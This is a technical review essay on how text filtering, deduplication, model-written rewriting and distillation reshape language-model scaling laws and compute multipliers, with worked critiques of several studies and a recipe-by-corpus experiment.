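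Most of that gap can't count as a gain from filtering. Phi-1 scored 29% before it was trained on the exercises. GPT-3.5 also wrote the exercises, which, like the test, involved completing short Python functions from a description. Phi-1's training compute doesn't include the compute GPT-3.5 used to write the text.

A comparison between 350-million-parameter models isolates the filter's effect better. On unfiltered code, the score levelled off at 12.2% after about 200 billion tokens. On the filtered part, it reached 17.7% after about 75 billion, even though that meant training on the same 6 billion tokens around 12 times. If the unfiltered score really stopped rising, the compute multiplier at 17.7% is undefined. But Gunasekar and colleagues trained only two sizes of model, which is too few to show how the gain changes with scale. Testing the claim about shape requires many runs on each corpus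 to fit separate scaling laws.

### Twenty-three versions of one corpus

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from 3 trillion tokens of English Common Crawl text. They made fourteen by filtering and deduplication. The filters removed offensive and malformed pages, and sorted the rest by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links between pages. For the other nine, a language model with 7 billion parameters rewrote pages as clear articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. The researchers used the rewritten text alone or mixed it with ordinary web text.

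The researchers trained over 2,000 models, ranging from 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens each, and fitted the Chinchilla scaling law to the results for each dataset. No token was repeated during a model's training. They measured every model's loss on the same held-out web text and the same books, papers and other collections, regardless of its training data.

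All three kinds of change affected every constant in the law. The table shows some of the fits. Rows two to four each add a step to the row above, and the last two rows come from the separate rewriting experiment.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
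| Malformed pages removed too | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact copies removed too | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Web text, rewriting experiment | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Rewritten as questions and answers | 14,378 | 0.47 | 1,586 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

A gain acts as a fixed compute multiplier if it changes only A and B, which none of the steps in the table does. Removing offensive pages raised α and lowered β, so the loss fell faster with model size but more slowly with data. Removing exact copies lowered all five constants. The lower A, B and E reduce the loss, but the lower exponents make it fall more slowly, so the net gain depends on scale. Going by the exponents alone, the compute multiplier from removing copies would shrink by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in compute. The lower E has the opposite effect and would make the multiplier very large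 for any loss close to the old value of E.

The fitted curves for different datasets often cross, and the best dataset for a fixed amount of compute may not be the best for a fixed amount of text or a fixed model size. Ardalani and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a filter from small experiments. Their results partly support the claim in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, since the shape of the curve did change, but cleaner text didn't reliably improve it. For example, filtering for pages with a high PageRank did no better than the unfiltered baseline.

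Changes in the exponents also affect how much text a developer needs. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best number of training tokens grows 3.3-fold on the starting text and fivefold once the offensive pages are removed. A filter can therefore bring a shortage of text closer both by removing text and by making the best number of tokens grow faster with compute. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 182 between the laws fitted to different datasets. A lab that used one ratio for every dataset could badly misjudge how much each was worth.

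### How far to trust the fits

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their existence. The largest models trained on filtered text had 8 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 40 billion tokens. A run with both would take about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Llama 3.1 took about 20,000 times as much, so the factor of 182 is an extrapolation.

The most striking gains from deduplication are projected. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact copies cut the corpus by only 17% but improved compute efficiency a hundredfold. In their projections, training with near-copies removed takes a tenth of the compute needed with only exact copies removed, and 300 times less than training on the full corpus. These three figures can't all hold at the same loss, because a hundredfold gain followed by a tenfold gain would be a thousandfold gain, not a 300-fold one. Each figure depends on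 the point at which the projected curves are compared.

The constants also have problems. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the third row of the table implies a loss of about 9, whereas the refitted Chinchilla law gives about 2.5. Guessing at random from the 128,000 tokens in these models' vocabulary would give 11.8. Perhaps the published constants are averages over several test sets, which need not describe any real curve. A table in the paper's appendix has different exponents for the same datasets, and there removing exact copies raises β from 0.195 to 0.209 instead of lowering it. With those exponents, the multiplier barely grows or declines.

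Datasets with a higher α tended to have a higher A, and those with a higher β tended to have a higher B. Ardalani and colleagues see this as a tension between the exponents and the coefficients. But even with reliable measurements, fitting errors would produce the same pattern, because over a limited range of model sizes a steeper curve with a larger coefficient looks much like a flatter curve with a smaller one.

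The researchers fitted the law to 299 combinations of training and test text, and in 59% of them E was below 0.1, which is far too low for natural language. These failures were most common when the training and test text differed a lot or when there were few runs to fit. They then repeated the fits with a penalty that pulled E towards a value estimated from word frequencies. This cut the failures to 3.3%, and the differences between filters remained. But in 16% of the combinations, the uncertainty in the predicted loss was still at least as large as the prediction.

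The refitted results make it unlikely that filters change only the value of a token, but they don't establish how fast any filter's multiplier grows or shrinks. No run repeated its text, so the results also don't measure the disadvantage of having less text. The full filtering pipeline kept about 1% of the original 3 trillion tokens. The researchers started with that many so that 30 billion would be left.

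### Quality as a multiplier on tokens

Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, took the simpler approach that Ardalani and colleagues criticise. They keep the form of the Chinchilla law, fit it to accuracy instead of loss, and replace D with

D_q = D · exp(c₁ · diversity + c₂ · syntheticity)

Diversity is the text's compressed size divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. Syntheticity is high when another language model predicts the text well. The exponential is constant for any given corpus, so this formula assumes a fixed data multiplier.

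The formula was fitted to over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Its predicted accuracies had a correlation of 0.83 with the real ones, but this was measured on the runs used in the fit, not on new ones. The estimate for c₁ is −12.8, so less diverse text counts as more tokens. If compression shrinks one corpus to 30% of its size and another to 40%, the first counts as 3.6 times as many tokens, other things being equal. Taken literally, the formula would give a very high diversity factor to a corpus of one page copied over and over.

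The negative sign may come from the choice of datasets. The least diverse text was a set of paraphrases written by a language model, and these may have helped for reasons unrelated to diversity. Chang and colleagues also found that quality mattered most for models with up to 500 million parameters, and that the number of tokens mattered more once quality was high. An additive law with a fixed multiplier can't reproduce the finding about model size, because under such a law better data gives the same benefit at every size.

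### Returns that slow as a corpus grows

The value of a token may also depend on how much similar text the corpus already contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, using over 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters. They grouped similar documents into clusters and measured how tightly packed each cluster was and how far apart the clusters were. A corpus with many similar documents is dense. They then compared models trained on dense text with models trained on a selection with fewer similar documents.

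At both 100 million and 800 million parameters, performance on the dense text improved more and more slowly as the data grew, while gains on the more varied text slowed less. The researchers call the slowdown "sub-scaling" and add to the Chinchilla law factors that grow with the corpus and the model, so the curve bends more than it can under the original law.

Their explanation makes sense, but their formula doesn't quite match it. For dense text, they set the information gained from n samples at I₀ · n^(−α), with α positive. This falls as n rises, so a model would learn less in total from a larger corpus. The formula more plausibly describes the information added by the next sample.

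Training on more tokens per parameter could also cause a slowdown, as redundant text could. Chen and colleagues found that loss fell more slowly with compute when they trained models at higher ratios of tokens to parameters, up to about 50. Between 50 and 1,700, the rate stayed roughly constant. They cite the modest progress from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an example of sub-scaling, but the Llama 3 model in their comparison had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Its results could reflect that ratio as much as the density of its text.

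If density does slow the returns, selecting for variety and selecting for quality may have opposite effects on the multiplier. A varied selection's multiplier over ordinary web text would rise as both grew, for as long as fresh text lasted. A quality filter that favoured one style of document could make the corpus denser and lose some of its advantage even before any text was repeated. Fang and colleagues also found a much higher share of duplicates when they used more of the crawl, so doubling the amount of ordinary web text may add much less than double the effective data.

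## Training runs on rewritten and synthetic text

A developer who is short of text can repeat it, loosen the filter, or have a language model rewrite existing pages. Researchers have reported that models learn three to ten times as fast from a mixture of original and rewritten text as from ordinary web text. These figures don't include the compute used for rewriting.

### How rewriting works

Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They prompted Mistral-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite passages from the web corpus C4 in one of four styles: language a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult language, or a question-and-answer conversation. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to drop information from longer ones. They then trained new models on equal amounts of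 original and rewritten text.

The training data includes the original text as well as the rewritten text because models trained only on rewritten text became noticeably worse at predicting philosophy papers and old books. These contain tags and styles that the rewriter removes.

A model that rewrites existing text can take its facts from that text, so it can be much smaller than a model that has to write textbook chapters from what it learned in training.

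### Speed-ups of three to ten times

Maini and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They report that rewriting gives equivalent models with a third of the compute or a fifth of the data, but the gain depends heavily on the test. On the Pile, a collection of varied texts, training on 10 billion tokens of the mixture gave a lower perplexity than training on 150 billion tokens of plain C4, a 15-fold speed-up. On held-out C4 text, the mixture did slightly worse than plain C4, so its multiplier there is below 1. On eight general benchmarks, the mixture averaged 49.4%, while no model trained on real text scored above 47.6%, including one trained on ten times as many tokens.

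Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain in a larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds Common Crawl reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on Common Crawl alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on Common Crawl, and training on model-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

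The "larger data budgets" matter because this study's curves of loss against data all come from models with 1 billion parameters. Once a model that small has been trained on a lot of text, more text helps very little, and a developer would do better to train a bigger model. Suppose rewriting lets the 1-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 100 billion tokens as it would with a trillion tokens of web text, a tenfold speed-up. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, however, a model with nearly 4 billion parameters reaches that loss on about 75 billion tokens of web text, which takes only about three times the compute of the rewritten run. The developer with rewritten text could change the model size too, so a fair multiplier would compare runs that each use the best model size for their kind of text.

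Kang and colleagues' results also conflict on how the gain changes with scale. Their fits give most mixtures a lower E than Common Crawl, which would make the multiplier grow as the loss falls. But when they held the data at 50 billion tokens and increased model size, synthetic text became less useful. Estimates of E from small models are unreliable, so the second result deserves more weight.

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, the company DatologyAI (2025) claims a 7.7x speed-up for its own method, BeyondWeb. It trained 8-billion-parameter models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% rewritten text. The BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. The speed-up over the best rewritten pages in Nemotron-CC was 2.7x.

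DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits from reporting a large figure. Its comparison with RedPajama also includes a gain from filtering, because the company rewrote a carefully selected part of a different, better corpus. A smaller DatologyAI experiment separates the effects of rewriting and filtering by training 1-billion-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. Accuracy was 45.5% when the text was repeated, 49.2% when rewritten copies were added, and 50.4% with the full method, so most of the improvement came from rewriting.

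### Rewriting compared with better web text

All three headline speed-ups are measured against a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered Common Crawl, and Apple's researchers got a 4.7x gain over unfiltered text from selection alone. A developer who already filters well needs to know how much rewriting adds beyond filtering.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a harder baseline, the filtered DCLM corpus. They compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaging their scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM alone scored 13.8. The source text for the rewrites, a high-quality part of the FineWeb corpus, scored 11.8 on its own and 13.1 when mixed with Wikipedia-style rewrites. The same rewriting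 therefore has a multiplier above 1 relative to its source but below 1 relative to DCLM.

Of eight prompts from earlier work, only one, which turned pages into varied questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM. Four new prompts, which asked for maths problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials, also beat it. The researchers used these four to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, and its table format scored 17.2. They report scores, not speed-ups, and the 3.4-point gain cannot be converted into a compute multiplier without longer runs on DCLM.

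Rewriting can also lose its advantage as models grow. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for improving the text while keeping the original's meaning, structure and length. They compared it with Wikipedia-style rewriting by Mistral-7B. The table gives average scores over 22 tasks, where 0 matches guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Size of trained model | Filtered web text | With Wikipedia-style rewrites | With RePro rewrites |
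|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

The Wikipedia style helped the smallest model and hurt the largest, as would be expected from the fitted value of paraphrased tokens in Qin and colleagues' law. RePro helped models of every size, but it helped the larger ones less. In Niklaus and colleagues' repeated runs, however, the gain stayed at about 5 points with models from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. The decline with model size may therefore be due to particular prompts and rewriters.

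### Why rewriting might help

One explanation is that varied wording may help a model learn a fact and not just one sentence about it. Crude variation isn't enough, since Maini and colleagues got much worse results from replacing words with synonyms or deleting them at random. But variety does seem to matter. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for maths problems, Qwen 3 always included a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2, a rewriter of the same size, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models still learned more from SmolLM2's text, which was more varied. In a sample of 10,000 outputs per rewriter, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

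Rewritten text may also resemble the tests, which usually consist of questions and answers, a format web pages rarely use. The table format raised scores on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, by 18.7 points over DCLM. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a match with the benchmark's format for a general improvement in the data. Format can't explain all the gains, because Kang and colleagues measured theirs by loss on ordinary text. DatologyAI also found that adding more natural conversations to the training text helped only modestly.

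The last explanation is that the rewriter adds its own knowledge to the text. If this were the main cause, bigger rewriters should produce better text, but they mostly don't. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rewriters above 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

Some of the rewriting model's knowledge does reach the new text, however. About 40% of Maini and colleagues' improvement on general benchmarks over the same amount of C4 came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They suspect that Mistral-7B corrected errors as it rewrote. In one DatologyAI experiment, a model wrote continuations of 10 billion tokens of half-documents. Training on the halves and the continuations gave 46.2% accuracy, the same as training on 20 billion real tokens. DatologyAI notes that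 the model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have supplied facts that were missing from the halves.

### Measuring the text saved

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford group that wrote *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measures the gain from rewriting in units of text rather than compute. The group looked for the best 300-million-parameter model it could train on 200 million tokens of DCLM text with unlimited compute. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each document up to 32 times, the loss on held-out web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, even though the rewrites were in a different style from the test text.

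To convert this into a data multiplier, they used their earlier curve for the standard method, L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23. The offset and exponent determine the result:

((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.5

More precisely, they report 1.48x, and the gain had levelled off by 32 rewrites. Generating still more text of this kind would add little.

Joining the rewrites into long documents, called megadocs, raised the data multiplier further. One version puts all the rewrites of a page in a row, followed by the original, and raised the multiplier to 1.64. In another, the generator splits each page into pieces and inserts an explanation of how each piece follows from what came before, which raised it to 1.80. Megadocs let the models train for about five times as many steps before overfitting, which accounts for most of the megadocs' growing advantage as the number of rewrites increases.

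These methods reduce the amount of original text needed but use considerably more compute. The best run, with 32 separate rewrites per document, processed about 12.8 billion tokens in training, which took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Llama generated about 3.7 billion tokens at roughly 2 × 8 billion operations each, which took about 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Generating the text therefore took about 2.6 times as much compute as training on it, not counting the operations Llama used to process the original documents.

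### Who pays for the rewriting?

Most published speed-ups leave out the compute used to produce the text. The formula C = 6ND covers a single training run, and researchers comparing datasets usually fix the number of training tokens and treat the text as given. Often someone else has already generated it and put it online. The rewriter is usually also a public model that another company trained for other purposes, so the researcher only needs the compute to run it.

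Suppose a lab trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, a third of them rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model. Training takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The lab would need five times as much compute, 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, to match the result on web text, so it reports a 5x multiplier. But the rewriter had to read 20 billion tokens and write another 20 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, that took

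2 × (7 billion) × (40 billion) = 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP

The total is 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the multiplier drops to 2.0. If the lab then trains more models of the same size on the same text, it spreads the compute used for rewriting across all of them. The table shows the average multiplier, assuming that the text is equally good whichever model wrote it.

| Size of rewriter | Rewriting compute | 1 training run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
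|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 7 billion | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

One large run can spread the cost as well as many small ones. If a share s of the training tokens is rewritten text, each read once and as long as its source, the ratio of rewriting compute to training compute is

(2/3) · s · (rewriter's parameters / trained model's parameters)

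For a 500-billion-parameter model that gets a third of its text from a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, this comes to 0.3%. The omission therefore matters most in small experiments, where researchers measure the multipliers. It would also matter for large models if developers used large rewriters or threw away most of the output. Yu and Xiong keep only a tenth of what their rewriter produces, so each token they keep takes ten times as much compute to generate.

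Counting operations also understates the chip time that rewriting takes, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Maini and colleagues' rewriter produced 3 million tokens an hour on one Nvidia A100 chip, so their 85 billion tokens would take about 28,000 chip-hours. They say training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 chip-hours, but the speed they state implies nearly 11,000. Using the higher figure, a threefold speed-up would save about 21,000 chip-hours per run, which is less than the rewriting would take. If the rewritten text is used for only one run, the 3x gain becomes about 0.8x. A smaller rewriter, which they found to be three times as fast and about as good, would raise this to 1.6x.

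An efficient rewriter can eliminate most of the compute needed for rewriting. For 72 billion tokens, Yu and Xiong estimate that ReWire, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, needs 63,360 hours on newer H100 chips, while their own 1-billion-parameter rewriter needs 727 hours, including its reinforcement learning. Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase in about 14,700 hours.

None of these totals includes the rewriter's original training. In the worked example, if the 7-billion-parameter model had trained on 2 trillion tokens, that would have taken 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as 233 of the lab's training runs. If the lab counted all of that compute, it would need 59 runs to break even. For a lab that downloads a public model, the sensible amount to count is close to zero. For a forecaster estimating how much compute the whole field needed to reach some level of performance, the rewriter's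 training does count, but only once across everyone who uses it.

### A test with equal total compute

Yu and Xiong tested whether rewriting still helps when its compute is counted. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens, half from filtered web text and half from RePro rewrites, and it scored 29.7. A model trained only on web text with the same total compute, including the compute for rewriting, scored 27.9. It trained on 115.2 billion tokens, four times as many, because they counted the rewriting as three times the compute of the first training run.

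The result supports rewriting over one alternative, loosening the filter and training longer. The web-text model was trained for four passes over the best 40% of the available pages. A model of the same size trained only on the best 10% did better, scoring 28.6 with a quarter of the compute, although Yu and Xiong call the 40% run the strongest possible baseline. RePro leads the 10% run by 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the 40% run.

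The test also kept the model size fixed. In the same paper, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 55.9 billion tokens of filtered web text scored 35.4, and by the 6ND formula its training took about the same compute as the 115.2-billion-token run. Its corpus was twice as large, so this comparison isn't fair to RePro either, but it shows that a developer with more text could use the compute much better than by rewriting pages for a small model. RePro's advantage applies when both the model size and the supply of pages are fixed, so it is not a general compute multiplier.

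### Distillation and the frontier

Even if an index counted every operation, knowledge passed down from a stronger model would still cause a problem. Suppose a leading lab spends 10^24 FLOP on a model that scores 70 on some test. A second lab trains a small model on text written by that model and scores 65 with 10^22 FLOP. Reaching the same score with web text alone would have taken 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the second lab's curve of performance against compute has moved left by a factor of 20.

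If the leading lab has a model that scores 70 and wants one that scores 80, no existing model can write text containing the missing knowledge, because none has it. The lab can train on text from its own 70-point model, but it already has the corpus that model learned from. The gain from a stronger teacher shrinks as the target score approaches that of the best existing model, and disappears above it. Distillation is thus an unusual scale-dependent gain, because its multiplier depends on how far the trained model is behind the frontier.

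A multiplier that includes distillation can still help predict how much compute other developers will need to match today's best model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best model will improve. Most of the rewriting experiments trained small models on text from a generator that had been trained on far more text, so the multipliers from these experiments may include some gain that a leading lab could not get.

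It is uncertain how much of the gain from rewriting comes from the generator's knowledge, because rewriting can also make a page clearer or more varied. If that makes the page easier to learn from, it should help any model, including one stronger than the generator. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think that much of the gain comes from this effect. One is that, with the same generator, models of 1.5 billion parameters gained more from rewriting than models of 300 million. If the gain came only from the generator's greater ability, the stronger model should benefit less. But both sizes trained on the same 200 million real tokens, so both were still far behind the generator, Llama 3.1 8B.

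They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved itself without a stronger teacher. Further training on 1.3 million tokens of articles raised its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5%, while training on its own rewrites of the articles raised it by 16.6%. This is good evidence that rewriting can help a model learn a small set of documents, but the result may not carry over to training a leading model from scratch, because Llama had already learned English and a great deal about the world from other text.

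Ensembles provide a less direct test. Kim and colleagues built ensembles of self-distilled models, whose teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. As they added members, the loss approached 3.32, about the same as the 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models. Training on Llama's rewrites lowered that limit by at least 0.12. They conclude that rewriting does something different from ordinary self-distillation. The difference could come from the variety of the rewrites or from outside knowledge, since only Llama had read anything beyond the corpus.

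Training the rewriter from scratch on the same corpus as the student would separate these explanations. Kim and colleagues could not afford to do this with a corpus large enough to produce a competent rewriter. They cite one related success, in which a generator trained on the student's own corpus wrote new documents related to existing ones, and the student improved. But that method doesn't restate pages, so it can't show how much of a 5x or 7.7x speed-up would remain for a lab with no stronger model to learn from.

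## Experiments that cross old and new data with old and new model designs

Most of the experiments so far changed the training text and left the model design alone. They can show that one corpus is worth several times another in compute, but not whether better text has contributed more to progress than better models, or whether the two gains multiply when a lab adopts both. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggested that data accounts for most of the gain. One way to check is to train old and new model designs on both old and new text.

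### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast interviewer, and J. Han published an experiment of this kind on Patel's website on 8 September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe covers the network's architecture, its initial parameter values, the optimiser that adjusts them and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger corpus drawn from scrapes of the whole web. UltraFineWeb's makers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

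Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They used the same tokeniser and context length throughout, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in corpora from 2019 to 2025 gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the change in recipes gave one of 3.7.

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple model to the scores:

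score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

This fit explained 88% of the variance, so Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. A lab doesn't need a particular recipe to benefit from a particular corpus. With 12 free effects for 49 scores, the fit would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random, but that is far below 88%. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so the remaining 12% includes noise as well as real interactions.

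### Turning scores into multipliers

To calculate a multiplier, Patel and Han first needed a curve of benchmark score against compute for each recipe or corpus they compared. At each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and picked the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the model's own corpus. They then scored models of that size on the benchmarks, using at least three runs with different random seeds for each point on the curve.

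Next they take the reference's score at a given budget and find the smallest budget at which the candidate's curve reaches the same score. A compute multiplier of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP means that training on the new corpus matches the old corpus's score with about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which lies between two of the budgets they tested. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller run would train on about 1.7 billion tokens instead of 5.8 billion, so the data multiplier would be only about 3.5, counting tokens after filtering.

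The method is sensitive to noise in the scores. For example, the 2022-era recipe NeoX beat GPT-2's recipe at every budget up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but fell behind it at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han think this may be noise in the benchmarks, since NeoX still had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus. When a candidate scores below the reference at the largest budget, they have to extend its curve beyond the tested range to find where it would catch up. They did this for NeoX and for the Pile, one of the corpora.

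Patel and Han estimated error bars by resampling the whole procedure, but they expect the real uncertainty for recipes to be larger. Results for a recipe depend heavily on its settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. For every recipe except OLMo-2, they tuned the learning rate on a few small runs and used a fitted formula to set it for the others. For OLMo-2, they used the settings that Ai2 had published for models of about this size. If those settings were better tuned than the ones from the formula, some of the 3.7x would reflect tuning rather than design.

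Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from models and say that data contributed 3.24 times as much. This overstates the difference, because multipliers compound. The gain from data is about 3.6 doublings of compute and the gain from models is about 1.9, so data contributed about 1.9 times as much on a logarithmic scale.

### Do the gains multiply?

If the two compute gains were independent, a lab that adopted both the newest recipe and the newest corpus would gain 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. Patel and Han also compared the oldest recipe and corpus directly with the newest recipe and corpus. They report a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years.

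| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Range of one standard deviation | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
| New corpus | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 15 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.88 | – | 44 |

The gap is too large to be explained by the error bars. Over six years, the low ends of the two separate ranges compound to 2.8 and 9.3, which multiply to 26, while the high end of the joint range compounds to 20.

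This need not conflict with the finding that the two effects add up in score. Patel and Han tested whether they add up at one compute budget, whereas a multiplier compares runs at different budgets. Effects that add in score would also multiply in compute if every combination's score rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and the lines were parallel, because a given gain in points would then always correspond to the same factor of compute.

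The new corpus alone reduces the compute needed to reach the reference score from 10^19 to 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. For the gains to multiply, the new recipe would have to save another factor of 3.7 at this smaller scale and reach the score with 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. The joint gain implies that the two together need about 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so the recipe saves a factor of only about 1.25. The recipe may help less at small budgets than at large ones, or the newest recipe and newest corpus may work less well together than the additive model predicts. That model could fit most of the 49 combinations well and still be wrong about this pair, which determines the joint gain.

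The share of progress due to data therefore depends on whether data or models improve first. Suppose Patel and Han measured each separate multiplier with the other component at its 2019 version. A forecaster who assumes data improves first would then credit data with 12x and models with 1.25x. One who assumes models improve first would credit models with 3.7x and data with about 4x. Data contributes more in either order, but the two contributions are nearly equal when models improve first.

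The same problem affects attempts to divide up a known total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for about a 600th of the cost. The post suggests the saving might consist of 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms, 6x from cheaper hardware and 2.5x from running it more efficiently. These multiply to exactly 600 because the author, who says he is far from an expert, chose them as one plausible breakdown. The breakdown is consistent with Patel and Han's view that data mattered more, but it isn't independent evidence for it.

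Improvements to model design can also yield a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT and Olin College measured improvements to the Transformer one at a time by putting an older component back into a small modern model. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44x, and a newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships) gave 1.17x. The separate gains for four such components multiply to 3.55x, but when the researchers reverted all four together, the modern design's advantage was only 1.33x.

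They suggest that components from the same era work better together. Putting one old component into a modern network may do more damage than it did in its original network, so testing components one at a time exaggerates each gain. Part of the gap also comes from how they estimated the multiplier. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33x, while the individual training curves give 2.7x, which is still below the product but much closer to it.

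Multiplying gains gives the joint gain by definition if researchers measure each one on top of the previous change and at the same level of performance. For example, they can switch from the old recipe to the new one while keeping the old corpus, and then switch to the new corpus. If they instead measure each improvement against the same old baseline, the product equals the joint gain only if the improvements are independent. An index of effective compute that multiplies separately published gains for filters, rewriting methods and model designs will probably be too high.

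### A test with text to spare

Training with 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter requires a model with about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens of data. OpenWebText, the smallest corpus, holds about 9 billion tokens, so even the largest runs could train on it without repeating any data. This would still hold if the best ratio were as high as 48 tokens per parameter. The 12.0x is therefore a gain from data quality, measured where no corpus runs out.

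That changes just above the tested range. At the same ratio, a run of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP would use all of OpenWebText once, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would need about 20 passes over it with a model of 9 billion parameters. That model would have only one unique token per parameter and would probably overfit badly. At that scale, UltraFineWeb's advantage would come from its size as well as its quality, and the compute multiplier could become very large or undefined.

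Patel and Han emphasise that the gain from data quality might shrink as models grow. Bad text does a lot of harm to small models because it wastes their limited capacity, while large models may be able to learn from almost anything useful and ignore the rest. A strict filter would also force large runs to repeat their text many times. According to Patel and Han, developers now train some models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, which makes the shortage of good text worse. The experiments on filtered text support the general concern, since the best filter became looser as compute grew.

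So the 12.0x could grow at larger scales because old corpora were small, or shrink because filtering helps less. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger. One way to learn more with little compute would be to repeat it with a cap on the unique tokens in every corpus. With a cap of 500 million, the largest runs would make almost 12 passes over their text. The cap would remove the newer corpora's advantage in size, so the results would show how much their quality is worth when a run is limited by data.

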